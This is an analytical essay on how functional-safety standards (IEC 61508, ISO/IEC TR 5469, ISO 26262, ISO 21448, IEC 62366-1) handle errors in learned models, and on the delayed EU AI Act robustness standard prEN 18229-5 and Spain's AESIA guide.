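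Running a new system on live data without acting on its output can reveal some problems that testers did not list. The team in Toronto found this way that its software was discarding sodium results. The draft of Part 3 also recommends using failures in the field to identify new categories of perturbation. This improves later tests, but only after someone has already encountered the disturbance.

Statistics can roughly indicate how incomplete a list of incident types is. One formula, which I. J. Good developed from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of incidents. If a hospital has recorded 40 incidents and 10 of them were each the only one of their kind, the chance is about 25 per cent. The estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, and it doesn't indicate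 how much harm the new kind of incident would do.

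## How do safety standards for vehicles, medical devices and machinery handle these errors?

Safety standards for machines, cars and medical devices start from the injury that engineers want to prevent and work back to what must not fail, whereas robustness tests start from a disturbance. Most of the methods in these standards are older than today's machine learning models.

### Functions and integrity levels

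IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and many sector standards derive from it. For machinery, *AI at work* (2021) singles out IEC 62061 and ISO 13849. All of these standards cover *functional safety*, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. This includes an electronically controlled valve that has to open at the right moment, but not a thick wall around a boiler, which protects people passively.

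Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, which determines what has to happen to prevent an accident. A risk assessment then determines how reliably it has to happen. In an overview of the standard, IEC (2022) gives the example of a pressure vessel that might rupture. The *safety function* is to open a valve within two seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. It must reduce the risk by a factor of 150, so it may fail only about once in every 150 times it is needed.

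The required risk reduction comes from comparing the risk without protection to a tolerable risk. If an accident would otherwise kill someone about once in 10 years, reducing the risk by a factor of 80 makes that about once in 800 years. Engineering can't determine whether 800 years is long enough, and IEC defines tolerable risk based on the current values of society. The standard sorts the required risk reductions into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs).

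| Level | Risk reduction | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 | 1 to 10% |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 0.1 to 1% |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.01 to 0.1% |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.001 to 0.01% |

These figures are for functions that act only occasionally, like the valve. For functions that work all the time, such as steering, the standard limits the number of dangerous failures per hour. A level applies to a whole safety function, from the sensor to the valve, so a model cannot have one by itself.

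### Why a learned model fits badly

*Random hardware failures* come from wear and similar processes, and engineers can estimate how often they happen. *Systematic failures* have a definite cause, such as a wrong specification or a software bug, and engineers can remove them only by changing the design, procedures or documents. For bugs, IEC 61508 prescribes working methods that become stricter with each safety integrity level, rather than calculating a failure rate. Above all, engineers write down every safety requirement and trace it to the code that implements it and the test that checks it.

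Some evidence supports this attention to specifications. Britain's Health and Safety Executive looked for the primary causes of 34 incidents involving control systems. According to IEC's summary, 44 per cent came from the specification and another 20 per cent from changes made after the system had gone into use. With so few incidents, the true share for specifications could be from about 30 to 60 per cent, but even 30 per cent is large.

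A learned model has no such specification. Suppose a factory press has a camera and a neural network that stops the press when it sees a hand. The training pictures take the place of a written description of a hand. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, identifies this as a significant problem for checking such systems. (The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition.)

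If the network misses a hand in a grey glove, it will miss the hand again when given the same picture, so the failure is systematic. But engineers have no faulty line of code to correct. They can add pictures of grey gloves and retrain the network, but this may also change how it handles bare hands in shadow. In ordinary safety software, engineers usually design the protections against different hazards not to interfere with each other, so they can test each one separately.

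Testing can't easily make up for the missing specification. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 trials without a failure are enough for SIL 2 and 30,000 for SIL 4. That many trials are feasible with pictures, but the pictures have to be independent and resemble what the camera will see in the factory, which is hard to guarantee. For a function that works continuously, SIL 3 means less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. Demonstrating this would take about 30 million hours of testing without a failure, or some 3,400 years with one machine.

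According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), IEC 61508 does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above, because AI may make a system less predictable and harder to verify. The relevant table entry concerns AI used to correct faults, so it does not clearly apply to all AI, but the concerns about predictability and verification apply to any learned model.

### Relying on the model or surrounding it

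TR 5469 assigns each use of AI a *usage level* based on the role the AI plays. The examples here apply the levels to the press.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within the safety system | Stops the press when it sees a hand |
| A2 | Works within the safety system without making its decisions | Reports that the camera lens is dirty |
| B1, B2 | Helps people develop the safety system | Drafts control software or suggests test pictures |
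| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Sets the pace of work, and so how often hands come near |
| D | Is outside the safety function and isolated from it | Inspects finished parts, while a separate light curtain stops the press |

A second scale describes the technology. Engineers can develop *class I* technology entirely under existing safety standards. For *class II*, those standards are sufficient only with additional methods. For *class III*, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. According to TR 5469, deep-learning models are likely to be class II or III, even if the software libraries that run them are class I.

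A class III model is therefore acceptable only at level D, where it can't affect the safety function. Developers can rely on a class II model if they produce additional evidence, part of which links the data to the hazard analysis. The developers of the press would check that their data include gloved hands, that they have enough test pictures, that these cover the reasonable variations in gloves, lighting and angle, and that small changes to a picture don't change the network's answer. This evidence partly substitutes for a specification, because an assessor can at least see which hazards the developers considered.

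The alternative is to surround the model with a conventional backup, a supervisor that limits its outputs, or other models that vote. TR 5469 prefers designing the architecture to tolerate failures over only improving the model. It also warns that tight limits can make the model pointless, because its behaviour will then just copy the supervisor's.

Limits are harder to set for anything that moves. Suppose a learned model steers a warehouse vehicle and a simple supervisor applies the brakes when an obstacle is too close. At 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of a quarter of a second and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 1.5 metres to stop (0.5 for the reaction and 1 for the braking). If a heavy load halves the deceleration, it needs 2.5 metres. A supervisor without load data must always allow 2.5 metres, so the vehicle brakes earlier than necessary when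 empty.

*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system at level D. A model predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and shows the result to the plant's operators, while an independent emergency shutdown uses conventional logic. The shutdown still works if the model is wrong, but this separation doesn't stop an operator from walking into an area that the screen wrongly shows as clear. IEC's overview lists decision-support tools whose wrong results affect safety among the possible applications of IEC 61508, so the display may need its own safety requirements.

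The best argument for relying on a model is that simple devices cannot detect some dangers. A light curtain stops a press whether a hand or a sheet of metal crosses it, and workers may disable a guard that keeps stopping the machine unnecessarily. A neural network that recognises hands could avoid this. Simple devices also cannot recognise a pedestrian about to step into the road. Where a simple measurement can detect the danger, conventional protection is easier to justify, and a model can still be useful as an additional layer.

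### How far TS 22440 has got

The TS 22440 series is meant to supply the requirements that a technical report cannot set. BSI, the British standards body, says specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing it together. Part 1 contains requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. Manufacturers are to use Part 1 alongside existing functional safety standards, according to the scope in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project record.

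The comment period for the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026, according to its Serbian record. A committee draft is an early version that experts can still change substantially. This is the most recent dated step in the available records. Those for Parts 1 and 2 are older and show only that ISO/IEC registered the projects on 6 May 2024. Both parts have probably advanced since then.

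The timing also matters for IEC 61508. The second edition, from 2010, is still in force, and The 61508 Association expects the third in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The draft's scope, given in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, includes class I software directly but class II software only in combination with TS 22440. If TS 22440 is late, manufacturers that use class II models will have a new general standard without the specification it requires for those models. The work has been slow so far. The AI committee approved the project for TR 5469 in 2020 and agreed to hold a ballot on the requirements in April 2023 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

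### A broken camera, a low sun and a distracted driver

Car makers divide these problems between several standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of a car's electronics, whether caused by a worn part or a programming mistake. Engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the event could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent harm. The result is an *automotive safety integrity level* from A to D, or a finding that ordinary quality management is enough. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that the safety goal for the hazard receives this level, and the requirements derived from the goal inherit it.

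A car can also hit someone while every part works as designed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers harm from *functional insufficiencies*, which are gaps in the specification or limits to what the sensors and software can do. Engineers look for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances in which such a weakness becomes dangerous. They also have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

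| Event | What went wrong | Standard | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera breaks | Malfunction | ISO 26262 | A self-test detects the loss and the car slows down |
| The sun blinds a working camera | The sensor reached its limits | ISO 21448 | Radar as a second sensor, or no automated driving in low sun |
| The driver stops watching | Foreseeable misuse | ISO 21448 | A camera that monitors the driver, warnings, then a controlled stop |

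For vehicles, the cause of an error determines which standard applies, even if the effect is the same. An all-white camera picture falls under ISO 21448 if sunlight caused it, but under ISO 26262 if the camera's exposure control failed. The software that receives the picture can't always distinguish between these causes, so it should respond safely to both.

ISO 21448 also limits the third event by excluding deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, which ISO calls "feature abuse". A driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel so that the car detects hands on it is probably in this category. The AI Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse has no explicit exception for deliberate acts, so a provider that applies the automotive exclusion could leave out behaviour that the Act covers.

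It is also risky to analyse the events separately. Suppose the sun blinds the camera once in 1,000 hours of driving, and the driver is not watching 1 per cent of the time. If the two are independent, they coincide once in 100,000 hours. But drivers may pay less attention on clear, dry days, when the system usually does well. If they are not watching 10 per cent of the time in low sun, the two events coincide once in 10,000 hours. The same problem can affect ISO 26262, because a hazard gets a lower level if engineers expect the driver to prevent the harm.

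ISO 21448 can also cover errors from connected systems. Its scope, according to ISO, includes remote operation and communication with a back office where these can lead to hazards. The queue for remote help that left Waymo's cars stopped in San Francisco fits ISO 21448 better than ISO 26262, because most of those cars had not malfunctioned.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adds guidance for the parts of a car that use AI. It extends ISO 26262 to address malfunctions of the AI system and ISO 21448 to address its functional insufficiencies. It also covers AI that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as a model that optimises an engine's performance. Engineers still analyse hazards for the whole vehicle, and *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes how they then allocate the resulting safety requirements to the AI system.

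Developers refine these into requirements for the model. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists recommended sources for the requirements, including the definition of the input space, safety analyses, and weaknesses found in operation. For the blinded camera, a requirement might state how far away the model must recognise a pedestrian when the sun is less than ten degrees above the horizon. The developers would then need training and test pictures for those conditions.

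Under ISO/PAS 8800, each project writes an *assurance argument*, a reasoned case, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard does not prescribe how good the model has to be because, according to its introduction, AI has too many applications and changes too fast for detailed requirements. This approach suits a field in which no single threshold would make sense, but it means the company that wants to sell the car also has to argue that it is safe. Much therefore depends on how competent and independent the reviewers are.

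### Use error in medical devices

People can be part of a safety system under IEC 61508, but the standard does not consider human factors in detail, according to BSI's scope for the third edition. IEC 62366-1, the usability standard for medical devices, covers them much more fully. It defines a *use error* as something a user does, or fails to do, that leads to a different result from the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. This definition applies whether or not the user was careless. According to the standard's notes, such errors can come from a mismatch between the user, the interface, the task and the surroundings.

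Device malfunctions and *abnormal use* are not use errors. Abnormal use is a deliberate violation of normal use that the manufacturer could not reasonably have prevented through the interface. If the Chinese laboratory's information system were a medical device, the deliberate deletion of the letter F would probably still count as a use error, because the software could have blocked the release of the result.

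Manufacturers first describe who will use the device, for what and where, then identify the tasks where a use error could cause harm. During development, they run small *formative* evaluations to find weaknesses and improve the design. A final *summative* evaluation tests whether people can use the finished interface safely. The participants must represent the real users, and the conditions must be realistic. In a test of a dosing program, nurses might face interruptions and work from a chart that gives the patient's weight in pounds. If a nurse enters 154 as kilograms, the testers ask what led to the error, so they can find a cause in the design that the manufacturer can remove.

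Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration recommends that such tests include at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. A test with 15 nurses has a 79 per cent chance of revealing an error that 10 per cent of nurses would make, but only a 14 per cent chance of revealing one that 1 per cent would make. If none of the 15 makes an error, the true rate could still be as high as 18 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The tests therefore find common design faults, but they can't establish the kind of failure rate needed for a SIL. IEC 62366-1 doesn't require such a rate, and lets manufacturers choose which scenarios to test based on how severe the harm could be.

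Automation bias is harder to test in this way, because a short test can't reproduce months of good results, and participants who know they are being watched are likely to check more carefully than usual. Testers can mix some wrong recommendations in with the right ones and count how many of the wrong ones participants accept. This gives a useful lower estimate, but participants will soon become suspicious if every third recommendation is wrong.

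### Job applicants and benefit claims

None of these standards was written for recruitment or welfare. IEC 61508 defines harm as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. A rejected job application falls outside this definition, although losing a benefit can damage someone's health. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, so a provider can't show compliance with Article 15 just by following a safety standard for machines.

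There is still a strong case for using these methods in benefit systems. Suppose an agency uses a model that reads employers' records and flags people whose income seems too high for their benefit. A hazard analysis would begin with a possible harm, such as a family losing its rent money because of a wrong record. It would then lead to a safety function that ordinary software can perform, such as keeping payments from being stopped automatically when the record is more than 60 days old or contradicts another record. The agency would be putting conventional protection around the model, as a factory does when it guards a machine with a light curtain.

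ISO 21448 is useful in this field too, because much of the harm occurs without any malfunction. The health-care model that used cost as a stand-in for medical need worked as its developers had specified, but the specification was insufficient. A caseworker who approves every flag without reading the file is like the driver who stops watching. Agencies could test for this with real caseworkers under a normal workload, as IEC 62366-1 requires for nurses.

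A machine usually has a safe state, but a benefit office may not. If the system stops payments when in doubt, some claimants may go hungry. If it continues them, some may later have to repay money they have already spent. The least harmful option is often to continue the payment while a person reviews the case, but that takes staff. If an agency handles 200,000 claims a month, the model flags 2 per cent of them and each review takes half an hour, the agency needs 2,000 hours of work a month, or about 13 full-time reviewers. If a faulty data feed raises the flagged share to 20 per cent, it needs about 133 reviewers.

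Safety integrity levels (SILs) carry over badly to a system that decides claims. A SIL would look precise, but it would not show which claimants receive the errors. An overall error rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 200 wrong decisions a month. If a minority that makes up 5 per cent of claimants received half of them, its members would face an error rate of 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 1,900 for everyone else, and the overall rate would stay the same. A SIL also relies on the concept of "tolerable risk", which is difficult to apply where the law gives each person a right to a correct decision.

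Errors are even harder to handle in hiring than in benefits, where rules determine who should receive a benefit and an agency can pay back what it wrongly withheld. No rule determines who the best applicant is, and an employer can't measure how often it wrongly rejects people without seeing the rejected applicants at work. Pausing doesn't help an applicant if the employer fills the job in the meantime. Because a shortlist has a fixed number of places, an error in one applicant's favour usually harms another.

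Employers can still use the parts of these standards that don't require a failure rate or a safe state. They can list foreseeable misuse, such as ranking warehouse applicants with a model built for office jobs, and treat every change to the application form as a change to the system. They can also give recruiters a realistic set of applications with a few plainly wrong rankings and count how many of those errors the recruiters notice.

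## What will European standards require, and how far have they got?

No European standard yet specifies how robust a high-risk AI system has to be, and the one in preparation has no public draft. DIN, the German standards body, registered the project on 4 August 2026. The duties start to apply to the first providers on 2 December 2027, so the standard may well come too late for them.

### From one request to five parts

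In May 2023, before the AI Act had passed, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for it. This request, M/593, covered ten subjects, and The European Files lists robustness as one of them, separate from accuracy and cybersecurity. After the Act was final, the Commission replaced the request with *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the work.

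The new request moved the deadline from April 2025 to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the work. The August 2026 deadline has also passed without a robustness standard.

JTC 21 at first planned one "trustworthiness framework" for five of the ten subjects: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a notice from that period, says the committee was "urgently looking for experts" on the last two. The committee then split the framework into Part 1, on logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2, on accuracy and robustness. Part 2 is numbered prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). Comments on an early draft of it closed on 6 January 2026, according to a Serbian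 record, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

By July 2026, the plan had changed. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg, shows three parts covering logging, transparency and human oversight, but none for accuracy or robustness. Those two subjects returned as separate projects on 4 August, when DIN registered Part 4 for accuracy and its *AI trustworthiness framework* added Part 5 for robustness.

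DIN still lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", but the abstract describes a standard on transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* has the same abstract under the title "Transparency". Most likely, the committee moved transparency out of Part 1, gave it the number 18229-2, and started accuracy and robustness again under new numbers, which would make DIN's title out of date. The draft of Part 2 listed for January 2027 will therefore probably cover transparency, despite its title. The records contain no explanation of the change and no indication of whether any of the earlier text will go into Part 5.

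| Standard | Subject | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | Published |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft for public comment, May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft for public comment, May 2026; publication planned for 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 and -3 | Logging; human oversight | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | German edition of the draft listed for January 2027 |
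| EN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project registered on 4 August 2026 |
| EN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project registered on 4 August 2026; no draft listed |

### What the companion standards leave open

The risk management draft already requires providers to think about errors from people and other systems. CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) repeats the Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse and adds that this misuse can be intentional or unintentional. The company that sells a hospital's early-warning system would therefore have to consider what happens when a nurse enters a weight in pounds or another program sends old laboratory results. It would estimate the harm, reduce the risk and test whether its measures work.

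Providers must set their own objective criteria for how much risk is acceptable, because the draft does not set a level. One company could accept a drop of two percentage points in the share of deteriorating patients its system flags when laboratory results arrive late, while a competitor accepts a drop of five. Both might comply with the draft if they can justify their choices.

The quality management standard, EN 18286, supports a different article of the Act, which requires providers to have procedures for tasks such as design, testing and record-keeping. Good procedures make it more likely that providers run robustness tests and act on the results, but the pass mark has to come from elsewhere. The section on acceptance criteria in the cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, concerns attacks. Part 5 is therefore the natural place for requirements on accidental errors.

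### Will Part 5 be ready in time?

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for some systems and 2 August 2027 for others, according to a document on IPEX, an EU platform for parliamentary documents. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of 2026, postponed them, which spared providers from having to comply in August 2026 with almost no standards to follow. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems with uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as toys and lifts. The trade union confederation ETUC, in its *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), expected the package to have little effect on the committee's work.

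The other drafts give a rough idea of how long Part 5 might take. DIN's record for Part 2 starts on 9 September 2025 and lists a draft for January 2027, about 16 months later. At the same pace, a draft of Part 5 would appear in December 2027, when the first duties begin. The cybersecurity standard is due to be published eight months after its draft went out for comment. If Part 5 took as long, it would be published in August 2028, when the second group of duties begins. The Commission would still have to review Part 5 and cite it in the Official Journal before the standard created a presumption of conformity.

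This estimate could be too pessimistic, because Part 2 changed its subject during drafting and Part 5 may reuse text from the earlier draft. It could also be too optimistic, because the cybersecurity draft went out for comment more than eight months after its due date.

### What a provider can rely on without a standard

The duties in Article 15 apply whether or not a harmonised standard exists. Without one, a provider has to show directly that its system meets them, and its technical documentation must describe the solutions it chose and list any other standards it used. The provider can, for example, use the test methods in ISO/IEC 24029 and explain why it chose its perturbations and thresholds. Unlike following a harmonised standard, this does not create a legal presumption that the system complies.

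International standards can also be unsuitable. The European Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001, a well-known standard for managing AI within an organisation, could not be used to meet the Act's quality management requirement because its concept of risk and its overall aim are too different. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore no substitute for EN 18286, and it is even weaker evidence of a system's robustness.

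If the European Commission cites the companion standards, providers that follow them would be presumed to meet the AI Act's requirements only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", according to the Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*. For example, if the Commission cites the risk management standard first, a provider that follows it would be presumed to meet the risk management requirements but would still have to prove that its system is robust.

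Article 41 of the Act also allows the Commission to write *common specifications*, technical rules that create the same presumption as a harmonised standard. In early 2026, the Commission said it had no plans to write any, but could issue guidance to fill gaps left by the delay. It would reconsider if it received finished standards and found them inadequate. Common specifications are therefore unlikely to be ready by December 2027, because the Commission may not have a finished robustness standard to assess by then. Guidance is more realistic. It creates no presumption, but an authority would find it awkward to penalise a provider for following the Commission's own advice.

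The missing standard could matter most for biometric systems, such as facial recognition. Providers of most other systems on the Act's list assess their own compliance. Under Article 43, providers of biometric systems can choose self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise, they need an outside assessor called a *notified body*. Lacking a standard just for robustness would probably be enough to require an outside assessment, which would cost more and might involve a wait.

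### The Spanish guide

A guide by Spain's AI supervisor (AESIA, 2025) is probably the most detailed official interpretation of the robustness requirement so far. AESIA developed the non-binding guide in a pilot *sandbox*, a scheme in which companies try out the rules with an authority's help. The version of 10 December 2025 names prEN 18229-2 as the future robustness standard, but that plan has since changed.

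The guide is most concrete about what should happen when a system can no longer be trusted. The provider sets and documents minimum values for the system's robustness measures. If the system falls below them, it alerts the people responsible. If nobody responds within a time "established as safe", it shuts down automatically. Engineers could already build this sequence, and an inspector could test it by triggering an alert and checking that the system shuts down when nobody responds.

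The guide leaves the provider to choose the length of the wait, which is the hardest part. A hospital's warning system that waits ten minutes before shutting down may show wrong scores for all that time, but one that waits 30 seconds will often shut down while a nurse is still reading the alert. Automatic shutdown also suits a system that ranks employees for promotion better than a car in traffic, because the ranking system can stop for a week without much harm.

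AESIA asks providers to back up models, data and logs automatically, track changes to the data, design components that fail safely, and supply recovery tools. The guide's example is a system that helps the police detect false crime reports. It runs in several data centres, so people can still file a report at any police station if one centre fails, and it adds capacity when demand rises. New versions go into use only after passing automatic tests.

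These measures protect against an outage, but a copy of the model in Seville will make the same mistakes as the one in Madrid. An officer could catch real reports that the model rates as false by reading every report with that rating.

The guide also proposes testing this system by taking equal numbers of true and false reports, randomly changing 5 per cent of the words in each, and seeing how much the output changes. The procedure is easy to repeat, but it sets no limit on how much change is acceptable. Random substitutions are also a poor imitation of what people type. A frightened witness may leave out a street name or write "brake in", but is unlikely to replace "knife" with an unrelated word. Such a replacement can change the facts of the case, so a different output may be correct.

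### What the guide expects of deployers

Under the guide, a company that uses a high-risk system has to train its staff well enough to notice when the system is getting worse. Staff should know how to read the monitoring screens, know what the backup plan is, and report errors to the provider. The provider has to supply the screens, the training material and a channel for reports.

One of the better ideas is to sort these reports by cause. AESIA distinguishes between a deployer misusing the system, a system too inflexible for the deployer's needs, and a system that makes wrong assumptions about the deployer. If a recruiter keeps entering part-time work as a gap in employment, the provider should find out whether she misread the instructions or the form has no field for part-time work, which a log entry of only "user error" would not show.

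Other duties seem unrealistic. Deployers are supposed to know statistics that compare their system with other state-of-the-art models. A large bank could manage this, but a company with 40 employees that has bought a promotion tool probably could not.

Much of this advice may never appear in a harmonised standard. The European Commission plans to review the AI standards against a checklist under which requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. This makes standards easier to check but fits poorly with Article 15(4), which requires organisational measures as well as technical ones. For example, a standard could require a screen that shows when data are missing, but could hardly require an employer to have enough people to look at it.

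### Missing employee records

The guide's example about promotions comes closest to the errors that Article 15(4) describes. The system ranks employees using records from several sources. Errors that the provider cannot list in advance leave some employees with fewer records than others, and the system may rank them too low. AESIA describes two remedies. The system lists employees about whom it has less information than average and alerts staff, who look for the missing records. It also produces a second ranking, in which it estimates the missing information from employees with complete records.

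The first remedy works when an error affects only a few people. Suppose each of 100 employees should have ten records, but five have only six. The average is 9.8, so the system flags only those five. But if a connection fails and every employee has nine records instead of ten, the average is nine and the system flags nobody. Comparing each employee's records with the number that each source should supply would be safer. It would also stop the system from flagging new employees merely because they have had less time to collect records.

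The second ranking can be unfair to exceptional employees, because the system fills in missing results with more typical estimates. Comparing the two rankings is still useful. Suppose there are ten promotions. If filling the gaps moves somebody from 40th to 8th place, staff should find the real records before they decide. If it moves the person only from 40th to 38th, the gaps are less likely to matter.

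The example is good because it starts with a harm to a person and ends with something an employer can do. Elsewhere, the guide is much vaguer. It recommends committees with varied backgrounds to predict bad outcomes, and discusses at some length the philosophical idea of making AI safe by focusing on the worst suffering it could cause. Under "certification" of robustness, it suggests the Hippocratic License and RAIL, licences that restrict what people may do with software but do not measure whether a system withstands a missing record. The guide offers providers useful designs but does not define how robust a system must be.

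### Does cost count?

"As resilient as possible" could mean that a provider has to add every measure that is technically possible. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hospital's warning system loses its laboratory feed for ten hours a year. A second connection costs €20,000 a year and reduces this to one hour. A third costs another €20,000 and saves only ten more minutes, because all three connections depend on the same laboratory server. On the literal reading, the provider must add both, and keep adding connections for as long as that is technically possible.

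The law gives some support for disregarding cost. Article 15(4) does not mention it, and Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", which is not the same as affordable. A similar question once arose in EU medical-device law, where the 2012 European edition of ISO 14971, the standard for managing those devices' risks, said that reducing risks "as far as possible" left no room for economic considerations.

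The main counterargument is that a duty without a limit is impossible to fulfil, since one more backup is nearly always possible. Article 15(1) requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness. The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, takes this more flexible approach. Where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", it lets the provider use an alternative and justify it in the documentation. But this is weak evidence that the duty on accidental errors is also flexible, because the Act requires cybersecurity measures to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, and the sentence on resilience in Article 15(4) has no such wording.

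The most workable reading is probably that the state of the art sets a minimum, which a provider has to meet even if it is short of money. Above that minimum, the cost of a measure is weighed against the harm it would prevent. The second connection would be necessary if comparable hospital systems have one, but the third would not. Part 5 could settle much of this by describing the minimum for common types of system, but courts will have to decide if it only repeats the word "appropriate".

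### Can accidents and attacks be separated?

Like the Act, the planned standards separate deliberate attacks, covered in prEN 18282, from accidental errors, presumably covered in Part 5. Machine learning researchers, however, usually treat resistance to attacks and resistance to natural changes as two kinds of robustness, as Tamponi and colleagues explain. Legal experts and engineers can therefore mean different things by "robustness". *Robustness in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte, Rateike and Finck, compares the legal term with its uses in machine learning to help standards writers.

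The objection to dividing errors by intention is that a system cannot detect whether an error was deliberate. If 1,000 training pictures have the wrong labels, the model learns the same mistake whether a tired employee or an intruder mislabelled them. The company may not find out which it was for months, if ever.

The division makes more sense for testing, since attackers, unlike careless users, look for the worst case. The cybersecurity draft still blurs the boundary by including a section on "model flaws". A flaw can cause failures without any attacker, so that section's measures for finding and correcting flaws would also help with accidental errors.

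The nurse who exaggerates a patient's condition to get a bed sooner could fall between the two standards. She acts deliberately, but she is not one of the "unauthorized third parties" that prEN 18282 addresses. The risk management draft can cover this case because its definition of misuse includes intentional acts. The division can therefore work if providers start with one list of everything that can go wrong with their data and then decide which tests each item needs. If one team uses the cybersecurity standard and another uses Part 5, each may assume that the other is handling cases like the nurse's.

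### Can one standard guide every sector?

Part 5 belongs to a series of *horizontal* standards, which apply to AI systems in all sectors. Tamponi and colleagues argue that this cannot work for robustness without more specific standards as well, because the relevant disturbances depend on the use, the data and the type of model. Even the measure of success differs. A filter that selects videos for children should let through as few harmful ones as possible, even if it also blocks many harmless ones. A system that detects shoplifters may tolerate false alerts if it catches most thefts. (The people it wrongly accuses might disagree.)

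Their longer example is less convincing. It compares two studies of similar neural networks for medical images. One tested a kidney-cancer classifier against six kinds of attack, and the other tested a tuberculosis classifier from a Chinese hospital on American X-rays. The tests are very different partly because the researchers chose to study different problems. The kidney-cancer classifier would also encounter images from unfamiliar hospitals. Under the AI Act, the attacks would come under cybersecurity rather than the robustness standard.

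The Commission's research centre prefers a few horizontal requirements, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary. It also wants the horizontal requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear", but Tamponi and colleagues think these two aims can hardly be met together. They note that request M/593 is more flexible. It allows specifications for particular uses, and where a standard cannot cover every use, it calls for at least a range of technical options and guidance on choosing between them.

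Their solution is for horizontal standards to contain the principles and vocabulary, and for standards in each field to list the likely disturbances and suitable tests. A public collection of methods would be updated as providers gained experience. Galisai (2026) similarly proposes that horizontal standards define the process and the evidence, and that sector profiles set the thresholds.

This is a sensible division of labour, but it would take years. The July list from Portail Qualité includes standards for technologies, such as computer vision, but no robustness standard for hiring, education or policing. The collection of methods could grow faster, but following its advice would not create a presumption of conformity, so a provider that used even the best method would still have to prove that its system meets the legal requirements.

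In the meantime, besides telling providers to choose suitable tests, a horizontal standard could require all of them to test for missing, late, duplicated and contradictory data, since these occur in all sectors, and to state how long the system takes to recover. It could also adopt the rule in the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 that testers set and justify a threshold in advance. Such a standard would not settle whether a loss of two percentage points is acceptable for a hospital, but it would make it difficult to call a system robust after testing it only on typos.

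The Commission may want more than this. Under its checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards against the checklist, and one of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements. Part 5 could have the same problem if it leaves all thresholds to providers.

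### Who gets to see the drafts?

The experts who write Part 5 will decide which errors every provider has to test for, but outsiders cannot easily find out who they are. CEN and CENELEC do not publish working drafts, and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who said what or who a participant works for. In July 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and meeting minutes.

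Euronews (2025) reported that the group had counted 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55 per cent represented companies or consultancies and 9 per cent represented civil society. The European Commission cites a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half. The two results could both be right, because they come from different counts, and a self-employed consultant could be "independent" in one and part of a consultancy in the other. Anyone could check this if the members' affiliations were published.

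In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The European Commission argues that drafts can stay secret because the ruling applies only to standards the Commission has cited in the Official Journal. It says that earlier drafts have no legal effect, and that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which own the copyright. Anyone can still comment when a draft reaches its public enquiry.

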